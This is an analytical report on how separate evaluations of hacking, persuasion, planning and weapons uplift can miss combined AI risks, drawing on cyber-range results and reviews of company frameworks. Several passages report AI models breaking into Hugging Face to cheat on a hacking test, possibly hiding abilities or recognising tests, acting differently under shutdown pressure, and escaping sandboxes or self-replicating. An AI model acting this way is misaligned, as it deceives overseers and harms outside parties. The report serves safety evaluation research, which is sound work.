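The threshold Raman and colleagues propose doesn't fully reflect their own argument. They would call a model an intolerable risk if it raised an attacker's chance of success by at least 25 percentage points at any stage of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. Suppose an attack has four necessary stages, each with a 20% chance of success. A model that raised each chance to 40% would stay below the threshold at every stage, but it would make the whole attack sixteen times as likely to succeed. Raman and colleagues do ask evaluators to consider interactions, but they don't say how. They noted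 a similar gap in OpenAI's original framework, which acknowledged such interactions but didn't account for them in its thresholds.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one anonymous participant wrote that automated persuasion, autonomy, and help for novices with hacking and weapons "increase tail risk", meaning the chance of a rare and extreme outcome. This one opinion doesn't establish whether the three together add more risk than the sum of what each adds alone.

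### Whether several moderate abilities are enough

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) propose in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a system might be dangerous without being outstanding at anything if its capabilities strengthen each other. They argue that several moderate abilities may support effective action when someone combines them in a suitable workflow, and that even a narrow ability can have large consequences if it operates through a powerful interface. They therefore want evaluators to examine the whole deployed system, including its tools, memory and permissions.

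The idea is plausible. As the table of repeated tries showed, good planning can turn a step that works half the time into one that works seven times out of eight. But the claim depends heavily on having a "suitable workflow". Someone has to divide the attack into steps that a moderate ability can handle, and an attack with one very hard step can't be divided that way.

Sienicki and Sienicki give a formula with a term for the interaction between each pair of factors, but they measure nothing and don't estimate the size of any of these terms. They also say that their argument doesn't show that moderately capable systems could cause human extinction or another permanent catastrophe. To show that, someone would have to explain how a particular system could get past safeguards and why people couldn't recover.

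### What the model cannot supply

The main objection to all of these mechanisms is that materials, institutions and defenders limit what an attacker can do, however skilled the model is. CSIS explains this with a ladder and a gate. The gate is the point at which a given harm becomes feasible for a given actor, and a higher gate means a more difficult attack, though not necessarily a more harmful one. The actor starts with some rungs of the ladder, such as money, expertise, equipment, staff and access, and an AI system can add more. The gap between the top of the ladder and the gate is the actor's remaining distance to harm.

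Whether a model is nearly harmless or decisive can depend on what its user already has. A model can explain how uranium enrichment works, but an ordinary person would still lack centrifuges and uranium. For a state that already has nuclear scientists and civilian reactors, technical advice might remove one of the last obstacles to a nuclear weapon, as David Allison and Stephen Herzog argued in 2025. Similarly, a model can write any amount of propaganda, but its user also needs an audience that trusts the source.

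In many attacks, no amount of expertise can make up for missing materials. Getting the materials is a necessary step, so the model's skills help only if one of them provides a way to do that.

Physical limits matter least for planning combined with hacking, because the whole attack can happen online. CSIS also notes that AI training favours skills that are easy to check, such as coding. Defenders benefit from the same progress. After OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days. In a competition run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, AI systems found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 patches. A combination of skills that is superadditive in a test without defenders could therefore be much less dangerous against defenders who have similar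 tools.

Bengio and colleagues reply that physical limits slow defenders too. Even with help from friendly AI systems, people would need months or years to develop, clinically test and mass-produce a vaccine against a new virus. AI could therefore help attackers and defenders equally without the two effects cancelling out.

A stronger form of the objection comes from Michael Vermeer, a RAND researcher, who wrote in Scientific American in 2025 about whether AI could cause human extinction. He and his team concluded that an AI system would need all of the following:

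- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as the means to launch nuclear weapons
- the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide its actions for long enough
- the ability to keep operating without people to support it

If any of these four were missing, the attempt would fail. This is a reason to think extinction is unlikely, but it also implies extreme complementarity. A system with three of the four would pose no risk of this kind, so the whole risk would appear when it acquired the last one.

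Sienicki and Sienicki reject lists like this as a general model of catastrophe. Multiplying the factors together makes the risk zero whenever any one of them is zero, and they think analysts should have to justify that assumption for each pathway. For instance, a system without direct access to tools can still cause harm if people act on its advice, and a single action can have lasting effects even if the system then stops running. Much of the disagreement disappears once we specify the harm. Vermeer's list is for an AI system that deliberately kills everybody, which is about as demanding a goal as possible. A person using AI to attack a hospital's computers doesn't need a system that could survive without humans.

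The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that an AI system would not need advanced technology to cause human extinction. If it controlled a population, it could order some people to kill others, or have a small group build weapons under a false pretext. Control over people would then replace most of the technical knowledge. However, the argument assumes the system has already taken control, and most of the difficulty probably lies in doing so.

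Raman and colleagues accept that giving novices knowledge of these weapons might be tolerable if physical limits, such as unobtainable materials, left them almost no chance of using it successfully. They still recommend strict thresholds because nobody has reliable estimates of that chance. Their case for caution would weaken if good estimates showed that physical limits keep the chance of success near zero.

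### Whose will the attack needs

When an AI system acts without a harmful instruction, a dangerous skill leads to harm only if the system also has a propensity to take dangerous actions. If an expert hacking system never attacks anyone, making it a better hacker adds no risk of this kind. But if a change in training gives it even a slight tendency to break rules, that tendency is far more dangerous than it would be in a system that can barely hack.

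*Bench-2-CoP* (2025), a study of how well AI benchmarks fit European rules, combines a model's capabilities with its propensities. In its analysis, the risk of cyberattacks starts with knowledge of software flaws, which becomes dangerous when the model can also operate computer systems and tends to disregard rules. For weapons, it combines knowledge with a readiness to use it destructively. Like the other accounts, it proposes these combinations without measuring them.

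The harmful tendency can be a willingness to cheat rather than hostility. CSIS reports that the models that broke into Hugging Face were trying to get information that would help them cheat on a hacking test. They had the skill to break into another company's systems and were willing to do it for a better score.

In misuse, the intent to cause harm comes from a person. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as intentional harm by humans who use a competent model. The model needs no harmful goals, and an obedient model may be more dangerous than an unreliable one. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore use separate variables for misuse and for misalignment, in which a system departs from its intended goals. The two have different causes and require different safeguards.

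A model that refuses harmful requests is safer than one that complies only if users can't get around its refusals. Raman and colleagues judged in 2025 that users could easily bypass nearly all safeguards with carefully written prompts or remove them with further training. When a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), anyone with enough skill and computing power can retrain it. A user may also hide the purpose of an attack by dividing it into requests that each look harmless. To assess the risk of misuse, evaluators need to know how often a model helps a user who is determined to get around its refusals.

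How often a system takes a dangerous action that nobody asked for is a different quantity, and a low figure for one doesn't guarantee a low figure for the other. Either may also depend on the circumstances. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a system might accept a greater risk of discovery if it has evidence that its operators will soon shut it down or replace it. A system that behaves well in an ordinary test might therefore behave differently under such pressure, even if its skills haven't changed.

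## Why tests of one domain can miss the combined risk, and when they do not

A hacking test and a persuasion test can supply at most three of the four values in the interaction formula. Evaluators have to infer the fourth, R(AB), which is the risk when an attacker has both capabilities. They can easily get it wrong, although in some cases they don't need to know it.

### Moderate gains below every threshold

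Suppose an attack has four necessary steps, and an attacker completes each with probability 0.5 once the earlier ones have succeeded. The whole attack succeeds with probability 0.0625. A new model raises the probability for each step to 0.7. Four teams each test one step, and each will flag the model if the improvement in its step alone makes the whole attack at least 1.5 times as likely. Each team finds that its step makes the attack 1.4 times as likely, so none flags the model. Together, the four improvements make the attack 3.8 times as likely, raising its probability to 0.24.

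Lower thresholds would catch this model, but they would also cause false alarms. The table shows how much the attacker's chance can grow before any step passes its threshold:

| Threshold for each step | Growth if one step reaches it | Growth if all four reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.2 times | 2.1 times |
| 0.7 | 1.4 times | 3.8 times |
| 0.8 | 1.6 times | 6.6 times |
| 0.9 | 1.8 times | 10.5 times |

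A threshold of 0.6 limits the increase in the attacker's overall chance of success to about double, but it also stops a model that improves only one step and makes the attack 1.2 times as likely. No fixed level avoids both problems, because the right level for one step depends on the other three. Raman and colleagues recommend leaving a margin of safety below each threshold to allow for uncertainty. That margin should probably be larger when a model could improve more steps. With eight necessary steps instead of four, a threshold of 0.7 would let the attacker's chance grow almost fifteenfold.

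Studies of uplift have the same problem. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring uplift as people's performance with the model divided by their performance without it, and gives a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest effect a study should be designed to detect. A model that tripled the chance of success at each of four necessary steps, say from 0.1 to 0.3, would stay below that level at every step but make the whole attack 81 times as likely.

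It's hard to tell how much combined growth the developers' actual thresholds allow, because most of them have no numbers. Stelling and colleagues scored eight of the twelve companies at 10% or less on quantitative thresholds. Companies typically write "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful".

### Tests without people and tests without tools

Hacking tests usually give an agent a network to attack but no employees to deceive. In persuasion tests, the model usually has someone to talk to but no tools for breaking into that person's accounts. These restrictions make sense because evaluators couldn't judge an agent's hacking skill from a success if it could also have used deception, and because deceiving real people raises ethical problems.

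But the restrictions also remove routes that a real attacker would have. Suppose an agent could get into a company's network 30% of the time by hacking and 30% of the time by deceiving an employee, independently. If it could try both, it would get in 51% of the time. This combination is subadditive, but each test alone still greatly understates what the agent can do. Single-domain tests can miss a large risk even when the capabilities don't strengthen each other.

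The error can be much larger when one capability makes another more effective. Suppose people grant 5% of requests from a stranger and 40% of requests from a colleague's real account. A persuasion test without tools would find a success rate of 5%. An agent that could take over the colleague's account half the time, and wrote as a stranger otherwise, would succeed 22.5% of the time.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) makes a similar point about test tasks in general. A model that answers 60% of a standard set of security questions correctly will probably do about as well on other questions from the same set. But attackers don't draw their tasks from a standard set, and they may try approaches that the evaluators never thought of.

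### A novice at every other stage

Researchers can measure how much a model helps with one stage of an attack by holding the other stages at the level a novice reaches without help. This is the right way to isolate one kind of help, but a real user can use the model at every stage and can also ask it for help with planning or persuasion.

Take a model that raises one necessary stage from 0.2 to 0.8, in an attack with three other stages:

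| Chance at each of the other three stages | Who this describes | Increase in the chance of the whole attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | A novice without help | 0.0006 |
| 0.5 | A novice whom the model also helps elsewhere | 0.075 |
| 1.0 | An expert who finds the other stages easy | 0.6 |

The test result for the one stage is the same in every row, but risk increases 125 times as much in the second row as in the first. Evaluators could also make the opposite mistake of judging a model by the bottom row when its likely users are novices.

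The results of uplift studies also depend on how people use the model. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that these studies vary how well participants know the model, how often they can practise with it, which extra tools it has and how much computing power it spends on an answer. A study that fixes all of these at a low level will understate the model's help even at the stage it tests.

### Nobody responsible for the combination

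Someone has to put the separate results together, and few companies have promised to assign that job. Stelling and colleagues checked twelve companies' frameworks for a central risk team that coordinates all of the company's AI risk management, and found none that clearly established one. NVIDIA scored 50% for mentioning risk management teams, Naver scored 25%, Magic scored 10% and the other nine scored zero.

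Their criteria also ask for a named owner for every key risk, and only Microsoft scored above 50% on this. Even a company with full marks might overlook combined risks, because it could make one executive responsible for hacking and another for persuasion without asking either to assess what a model could do with both.

Some companies do bring their results together. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on all of the capabilities the company tracks. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, commits to sharing its capability evaluation results with a governance board at least every six months. These groups are well placed to consider combinations, but they may not do so. Stelling and colleagues graded published commitments, not behaviour, so a low score is only weak evidence of what happens inside a company.

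### Ruling out an attack at one step

A single-domain test can still be enough to show that an attack is unlikely to succeed, if the model reliably fails at a step the attack requires. The chance of completing every necessary step can't be higher than the chance of completing the hardest one. If that chance is at most one in a thousand, so is the chance of the whole attack. This limit holds however strongly the model's other capabilities interact, so evaluators don't need to measure the interaction.

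Meta relies on this argument in its *Frontier AI Framework*, which Stelling and colleagues quote. Meta calls its approach "outcomes-led" because it starts with catastrophic outcomes and works backwards to scenarios that could produce them. Each scenario covers an essential part of the route to an outcome. If a model doesn't "uniquely enable" that part, Meta concludes that nobody can use the model to cause the outcome, because "this essential part is still a barrier".

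The word "uniquely" weakens Meta's version. If another tool already lets attackers complete the essential part, that part is no longer a barrier, and Meta's model doesn't uniquely enable it. The model could still contribute to the outcome by helping with the rest of the route.

"Reliably fails" also has to mean a very low success rate if attackers can try many times. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. A short test can't show that the rate is low enough. If a model fails 30 times out of 30, its true success rate could still be almost 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

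Even if a model really does fail almost every time it tries to hack into a network, it may still be able to carry out an attack, because persuading someone to grant access can often replace hacking. Evaluators can partly solve this by defining each step by its result, such as gaining access, and then testing every way of achieving it, but they have to think of all the ways. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that they can, because AI systems learn from different and far more varied material than any person does and so might find routes that no human expert would consider.

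A person or another AI system might also complete the step that the model can't. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore recommend testing people alone, the model alone, and people working with the model. For example, suppose people alone succeed 10% of the time, the model alone 15%, and the two together 40%. People then succeed four times as often with the model as without it (an uplift ratio of 4), and 2.7 times as often as the model alone. A test of the model alone would have found only the 15% rate. Good evidence of this kind is scarce. Vaccaro and colleagues say the uplift studies published by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have small samples, missing control groups and inconsistent methods.

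The help could also come from a narrow AI tool. Raman and colleagues worry about general models used with smaller, specialised AI systems, which developers' frameworks tend to overlook. If a specialised system can do the one step at which a general model fails, that failure doesn't rule out the attack.

A valid result can therefore become outdated. A step that blocks attackers today may stop blocking them when another company releases a better tool, even if the tested model hasn't changed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, expects developers to reassess their thresholds regularly and revise them as society adapts to AI. But Stelling and colleagues gave ten of the twelve companies scores of 10% or less for monitoring changes in risk outside their own models, such as more capable attackers.

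### When the test understates the model

The argument also fails if the model can do better than the test suggests. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform at its best, and poor elicitation can make a capable model look harmless. Barnett and Thiergart give an example from CyberSecEval 2, a set of hacking tests published by Meta. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, at first exploited only 5% of the flaws in tests of one common type of software flaw. Google's Project Naptime then gave the same model better tools and a better way of working. With these, the model exploited 71% of the flaws on a single attempt and all of them when it could try several times.

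The original 5% would therefore have been a poor reason to rule out an attack. This doesn't show that GPT-4 Turbo was dangerous, since real systems are harder to attack than test programs. Companies differ widely in how well they explain why their elicitation should match an attacker's efforts. In Stelling and colleagues' review, OpenAI scored 90% on this criterion, while five companies scored zero.

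Barnett and Thiergart point out that moderate abilities make the problem worse. A model can learn some things from a user's instructions and examples, without further training. If it narrowly fails tests of every skill that an attack requires, a little help might be enough for it to pass them all. In the four-step example, separate teams would each judge a model just below every threshold to be safe, even though it was close to being dangerous at every step.

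Barnett and Thiergart point out that completing a task shows a model can do at least that much, but failing one doesn't set an upper limit on its ability, because better tools or training might let it succeed. They believe that more thorough testing can't remove this limitation as long as evaluators judge a model only by its behaviour.

Barnett and Thiergart make an exception in principle for misuse, because evaluators only need to find what an attacker could get the model to do. Evaluators may have an advantage over attackers, such as access to a version of the model without safety training or the ability to train it further for the test. Barnett and Thiergart think that evaluators can probably outperform amateurs but perhaps not governments, and that the advantage mostly disappears if the model's weights are public or stolen. In their view, the evaluations of 2024 didn't meet the standard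 of finding everything an attacker could get a model to do.

They see no such exception for an AI system acting on its own. The system might be better at using its abilities than evaluators are at finding them, and it might deliberately hide some. Further training can sometimes reveal a hidden skill, but only if people have examples of that skill to train on. Tests also can't settle what the system would choose to do. Evaluators can tempt it with what looks like a chance to cause harm unobserved, but if it behaves well, it may have recognised the test.

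Barnett and Thiergart's conclusion is more pessimistic than it needs to be for many decisions. They ran no experiments, and their case depends partly on treating anything short of a firm upper limit on a model's abilities as inadequate. If several skilled teams try hard to get a model to complete a step and all fail badly, a large hidden ability becomes less likely, though not impossible. That may be enough for a weak model and an amateur attacker, but it is much less reassuring for a powerful system that might be concealing abilities.

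Single-domain tests can also be enough when a developer compares a new model with an older one. If the new model is no better at any step, it can't make the attack more likely than the older one did, whether the attack needs every step or has several routes. This holds only if the tests covered all the relevant abilities and nothing else that attackers use has improved in the meantime.

### Tests that already mix skills

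A "single-domain" test can measure more than one capability. A long hacking exercise requires an agent to plan, remember what it has found and change course after a failure, so the score already reflects much of the interaction between planning and hacking. Cyber ranges extend this to attacks with many steps.

This is a good reply for planning and hacking, but the same exercise doesn't test persuasion if there is nobody to persuade. Evaluators also can't tell from a mixed score which skill is holding the agent back. Suppose an exercise requires both planning and hacking, and an agent carries out 90% of individual hacking tasks but produces a workable plan only 10% of the time. It will succeed in 9% of exercises and look like a weak hacker. That score is accurate when the agent works alone, but the agent's success rate could rise to 90% if an experienced criminal supplied the plan.

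### Whether one general score would do

Another objection is that better training often improves many capabilities together, so a model that does well in one domain tends to do well in others, as people do across different kinds of intelligence tests. If one underlying factor explained most of the differences between models, a general score might provide most of the information that the separate tests do.

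Vaccaro and colleagues cite research finding that scores on safety benchmarks often correlate with general capability. To make use of such patterns, they propose using past human trials to fit an equation that predicts uplift from public benchmark scores. Researchers would then run new trials only as spot checks or when the predicted uplift exceeds a limit, which would save a lot of time because a trial can take months.

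However, the cited research concerns safety benchmarks, which cover matters such as truthfulness and bias. It doesn't show how closely hacking, persuasion, planning and weapons knowledge rise together. The equation is also a proposal without results. It adds up the benchmarks' contributions and has no term for two abilities that matter more in combination, so it could underestimate the uplift from a model that is good at both. Predicting the logarithm of uplift would suit a chain of necessary steps better, because gains that multiply become sums on a log scale.

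Combinations would still matter even with a perfect general factor. If all four steps of an attack depended on the same underlying ability, any gain in that ability would improve every step at once, as in the example with 0.5 and 0.7. Evaluators could then learn about every step from a single test, but they would still have to work out the risk of the whole attack, which grows much faster than the test score.

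If capabilities rise together, developers could also have less time to react. Developers often look for precursor capabilities, which are milder abilities that they expect to appear before dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart warn that a precursor and the dangerous ability may have a common cause and appear at the same time, so the developer gets no warning. A strong general factor would make this more likely.

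If capabilities are only loosely correlated, a general score can hide a weak step. A model with a 0.7 chance at each of four necessary steps completes the attack 24% of the time. A model with chances of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 has the same average but completes it only 7% of the time. Improving that one weak step would make the second model much more dangerous than the first. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that a strong result on a reasoning test doesn't establish that a system can plan reliably, use tools or carry out a task, so the gaps between steps could be large.

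### Thresholds that start from a scenario

Starting from a scenario, as Meta does, makes it easier to notice that an attack needs several capabilities. One outcome in Meta's framework is widespread economic damage from fraud and scams, which clearly depends on persuasion, even though persuasion isn't one of the framework's risk areas. In Stelling and colleagues' review, only Meta and xAI published concrete scenarios or causal pathways, and they scored 41% and 31% for their risk modelling overall. No company published estimates of how likely or severe its scenarios were.

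Meta's method still depends partly on separate tests. Meta first checks whether a model is good enough at every capability a scenario requires. It tests whether the model could enable the scenario only if the model passes that check. For an automated attack on a well-protected company network, Meta's example of a required capability is solving hacking exercises at a professional level. A model with several moderate abilities could fail the first check and never be tested on the combination.

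*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025), a guide to designing evaluations, also begins with threats and scenarios and ends with a threshold for each critical capability rather than for risk itself. Raman and colleagues explain that risk thresholds are difficult to use in practice because estimates for rare or new kinds of catastrophe depend on debatable assumptions and may span a very wide range instead of giving a clear line. A capability threshold is easier to test, but setting one requires assumptions about the attacker's other abilities.

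Those assumptions need revising when a model is found to have an unexpected ability. Stelling and colleagues' criteria include a mechanism for this. Their example is finding evidence of instrumental reasoning, which means pursuing something, such as more access, because it helps with a further goal. They think such a discovery would probably require changes to several risk models at once. Eleven of the twelve companies scored zero for committing to update their risk models after such findings, and NVIDIA scored 10%. Google DeepMind scored zero even though its framework has thresholds for instrumental reasoning.

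Companies did slightly better on risks that they discover after release. Meta scored 75% for incorporating these risks into its assessments, G42 scored 25%, and no other company scored above 10%. Meta runs periodic exercises to look for new scenarios, without a fixed schedule. Outside these exercises, its process starts only when a model can carry out an existing scenario from start to finish, so a new ability that made several attacks moderately easier without completing any of them wouldn't trigger it.

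## Whole-attack tests that combine planning and hacking

Evaluators can test planning and hacking together fairly safely, because an agent can attack a practice network from start to finish without harming anyone. These networks, the cyber ranges mentioned earlier, consist of simulated computers with the accounts, files and security settings that a company might have. The evaluators choose where the agent starts, what it has to reach and how much computing it may use.

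On a typical range, an attack goes roughly like this:

1. The agent starts with a connection to the network but no passwords.
2. It explores the network to find out which computers and programs are running.
3. It uses a weakness in one of them to take control of a computer.
4. It searches that computer for passwords or other access that works elsewhere.
5. It moves from one computer to the next until it reaches the target, such as a protected database.

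An isolated task covers a much smaller part of an attack. Irregular, a company that tests the hacking skills of AI models, defines one in *Introducing SOLVE+* as "a focused task on a single problem in one main cyber domain". Often the agent has to retrieve a "flag", a hidden piece of text that it can read only after exploiting a flaw. The agent knows that the flaw exists and which system contains it, whereas on a range it isn't told where to look.

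In *CyScenarioBench*, which introduces a set of whole-attack tests, Irregular reports that models often do well on single tasks but fail when they have to put the tasks in order, choose between branches or repair their own mistakes. These failures suggest that single-task tests overestimate the risk, since a model that can't connect its skills is less dangerous than its scores on those tests imply. Irregular concludes instead that the tests underestimate the risk. That would be true if a later model learned to connect the skills without getting any better at the single tasks.

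### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a range called "The Last Ones", which simulates an attack on a company. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the range has about 20 computers in four separate sections of a network, and the agent must complete 32 steps to steal data from a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the 32 steps form nine milestones, so evaluators can learn something from a run that stops halfway.

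The agent may use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. No model can process that much text at once, so the software running the agent condenses the record of its earlier work. AISI's other range from this period, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on an industrial control system and has only seven steps.

AISI reported these results in the spring of 2026:

| Date of report | Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
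|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 3 of 10 | None |
| Around 1 May | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 2 of 10 | None |
| Later in May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Later in May | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | None reported |

Mythos was the first model to complete The Last Ones. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, AISI reports that Mythos completed an average of 22 steps over its ten attempts, while the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI had told Mythos to attack and given it access to the network, so the test measured its ability to attack, not its propensity to do so.

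Reported results for GPT-5.5 differ because AISI updated its figures. The Decoder reported 2 completions in 10, and AISI gave 3 in 10 a few weeks later in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. AISI attributes the improvement in Mythos to a newer checkpoint, a version saved later in development. AISI doesn't explain the extra completion by GPT-5.5, but one more success in ten could easily be chance.

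Both models had also taken AISI's 95 isolated tasks, which span four levels of difficulty. At the expert level, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos 68.6%, according to The Decoder, though AISI's April report gave 73% for Mythos. GPT-5.5 was slightly behind on the whole attack and, by The Decoder's figures, slightly ahead on the expert tasks, but neither difference is large enough to show which model was better.

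Comparing Mythos with older models is more informative. UC Today, a technology news site, pointed out that Mythos scored about the same as its competitors on the easier "apprentice" tasks and stood out mainly on the whole attack. But the harder isolated tasks did give some warning of the change, since GPT-5.4 scored only 52.4% on the expert tasks, 16 points below Mythos.

But nobody could have calculated the result on the range from the score on expert tasks. If each of the 32 steps were as hard as an average expert task, an agent with one attempt at each step and a 70% chance of success would complete the attack about once in 90,000 runs. Mythos completed it in 3 of 10 runs. Most of the steps must have been easier than an average expert task, or the agent had more than one attempt at them, or both.

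### What three completions in ten imply about each step

Suppose that the 32 steps are equally hard, that each succeeds or fails independently, and that one failure ends the attack. The chance of completing the whole attack is then the chance of completing one step, multiplied by itself 32 times:

| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
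| 96.3% | 30% |
| 98.4% | 60% |
| 99% | 72% |

Completing three attacks in ten would imply a success rate of about 96.3% per step, and completing six in ten would imply about 98.4%. An improvement of about two percentage points at each step would therefore double the number of completed attacks. Very few isolated tests could detect a change that small.

This calculation is only an illustration, partly because an agent that plans well can retry failed steps. If an agent gets three independent tries at each step, it needs only a 67% chance of success per try to complete the step 96.3% of the time, and a 75% chance to complete it 98.4% of the time. Two models whose single-try success rates differ by eight percentage points could then differ by a factor of two in their success rates on the whole attack.

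The steps also differ in difficulty, and their results are probably correlated. A model that doesn't understand one kind of security system may fail every step that involves it. At the extreme, if an agent were certain to pass 31 steps and had a 30% chance of passing the other one, it would still complete 3 attacks in 10.

Mythos averaged 22 steps over ten attempts, or about 220 in total, and the three complete attacks account for 96 of those. The seven failed attempts therefore averaged about 18 steps. If every step had carried the same risk of failure, they would have averaged only about 12. The difference could be luck, but it is consistent with an attack in which the early steps are easy and a few later ones stop most attempts.

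Cooling Tower is better evidence against treating all steps alike. The newer version of Mythos completed this seven-step range in 3 of 10 attempts, which would imply a success rate of about 84% per step, compared with 98.4% on The Last Ones. We therefore can't apply one network's per-step success rate to another. The number of steps is also a poor guide to difficulty, since the seven-step attack was harder than the 32-step one.

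Failing a range also doesn't show that a model lacks the skill the range is named for, because a model that gets stuck early is never tested on the later steps. GPT-5.5 and the earlier version of Mythos both got stuck on the ordinary office computers in Cooling Tower, before they reached the industrial equipment. AISI noted that Mythos's failure doesn't necessarily mean it is bad at attacking industrial systems.

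### Zero Energy

Evaluators had deliberately placed a route to the target in The Last Ones, but not in the network used for AISI's next major result. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two OpenAI models had completed its hardest range so far.

Zero Energy simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security company, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. The network has separate corporate, management and research divisions, encrypted or signed internal traffic and automatic protection on its computers. The agent started without passwords, and AISI gave it only an objective, which was to gain administrative control of the research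 division.

| Model | Completed attacks | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Mathur gives the number of attempts in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and adds that an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Some news reports gave GPT-6.2 Astra's time as about five hours, which was the time of its fastest run.

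AISI spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The institute's specialists therefore misjudged how soon models would be able to carry out this attack, despite having results from many earlier tests.

The agents also formed hypotheses about the protected systems, designed experiments to test them, combined what they had learned from different computers and built or repaired their own tools. AISI hadn't seen this behavior on its earlier ranges. It is hard to classify as either planning or hacking, because designing an experiment on an unfamiliar security system takes both technical knowledge and a judgment about which answer would help most with the rest of the attack.

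GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, while two other models always did. If the attack depended on luck at each of many steps, we would expect a mixture of successes and failures, as on The Last Ones. The results suggest instead that the outcome depended on some ability that GPT-5.6 Sol lacked or had too little of, though they don't show which one.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a more gradual change between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, with the average success rate on CyScenarioBench rising from 27% to 59%. Zero Energy is a single network, so one obstacle can decide every run, while an average over several scenarios depends less on any one obstacle. The Zero Energy result therefore doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't carry out whole attacks at all.

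Irregular also gave GPT-6 Astra 22 isolated challenges, and the model solved 20 of them at least once. This result isn't directly comparable to the 59% on whole attacks, which is an average success rate, because a challenge counts as solved even if the model fails most of its attempts. The gap between isolated tasks and whole attacks is therefore probably smaller than these numbers suggest.

*OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) quotes AISI as calling the result on Zero Energy "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a reasonable description of the models' abilities, because better tools, a larger budget or a human guide might improve their performance. But the models could do worse against real companies, which may have protections that the range lacked.

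An error in the network's settings also made the attack easier than AISI had intended. The agents could reach protected internal systems from the start, so they skipped the step of taking over the computers on the outside. AISI plans to correct this and to test models from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside, which should show separately how well they get in and what they can do afterwards.

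### Self-replication

Tests of self-replication, which Shevlane and colleagues call self-proliferation, also measure a combination of capabilities. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran an early set of these tests on the company's Gemini 1.0 models in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). The tasks included setting up an AI model on a rented computer. They would have learned little about such weak agents from pass-or-fail results alone, so they also measured how much help an agent needed from a human expert to finish.

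Phuong and colleagues measured this help in bits, the standard unit of information. For example, when an expert picks the best of several next actions the model proposes, choosing between two provides one bit and choosing among 16 provides four. An agent that needs two bits over a whole task is close to completing it alone, unlike one that needs a hundred. This measure can also show which steps the agent needs help with, which a single score for the whole task can't. They found no strong dangerous capabilities in these models, which are now several generations old.

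AISI published a larger set of tests, RepliBench, in the spring of 2025. It divides self-replication into four parts: obtaining resources, copying a model's weights out of the developer's systems, installing the model on new computers and keeping it running there. The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it reached that level in 9 of the 20 groups. The researchers concluded that none of the models they tested was yet a credible threat.

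AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 put the best models' success rate on self-replication tests at about 60%, up from about 5% in 2023. Both figures predate Mythos and Astra. They measure success on parts of the process, so they are less direct evidence about combined capabilities than a completed cyber range is. If a model had an independent 60% chance of completing each of RepliBench's four parts, it would complete all four about 13% of the time.

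In March 2026, AISI added SandboxEscapeBench, which tests whether agents can break out of the closed environments developers run them in. Escaping could be a necessary step in self-replication, but a model that is good at it might still have no way to pay for computers afterwards.

### Defenders, people and safeguards

Nobody defended The Last Ones or Cooling Tower, and agents faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Zero Energy had automatic protection but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an attack. Some protections that normally come with its software were switched off because they didn't work well in the simulation.

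Defenders would matter most to an agent that relies on retries. Suppose an agent completes a 32-step attack 60% of the time without defenders, and defenders have a 2% chance of detecting and stopping it on each try. With one try per step, the agent would succeed about 31% of the time. With an average of three tries per step, it would succeed only about 9% of the time. A range without defenders therefore overstates the benefit of persistence, which is part of what planning adds to hacking.

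In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, RAND likewise argues that hacking tests should include active defenders. RAND also saw one AI model use another model's progress on the same target, which saved time and money. Ranges usually test one model from a fresh start, so they would miss an attack that several models completed together.

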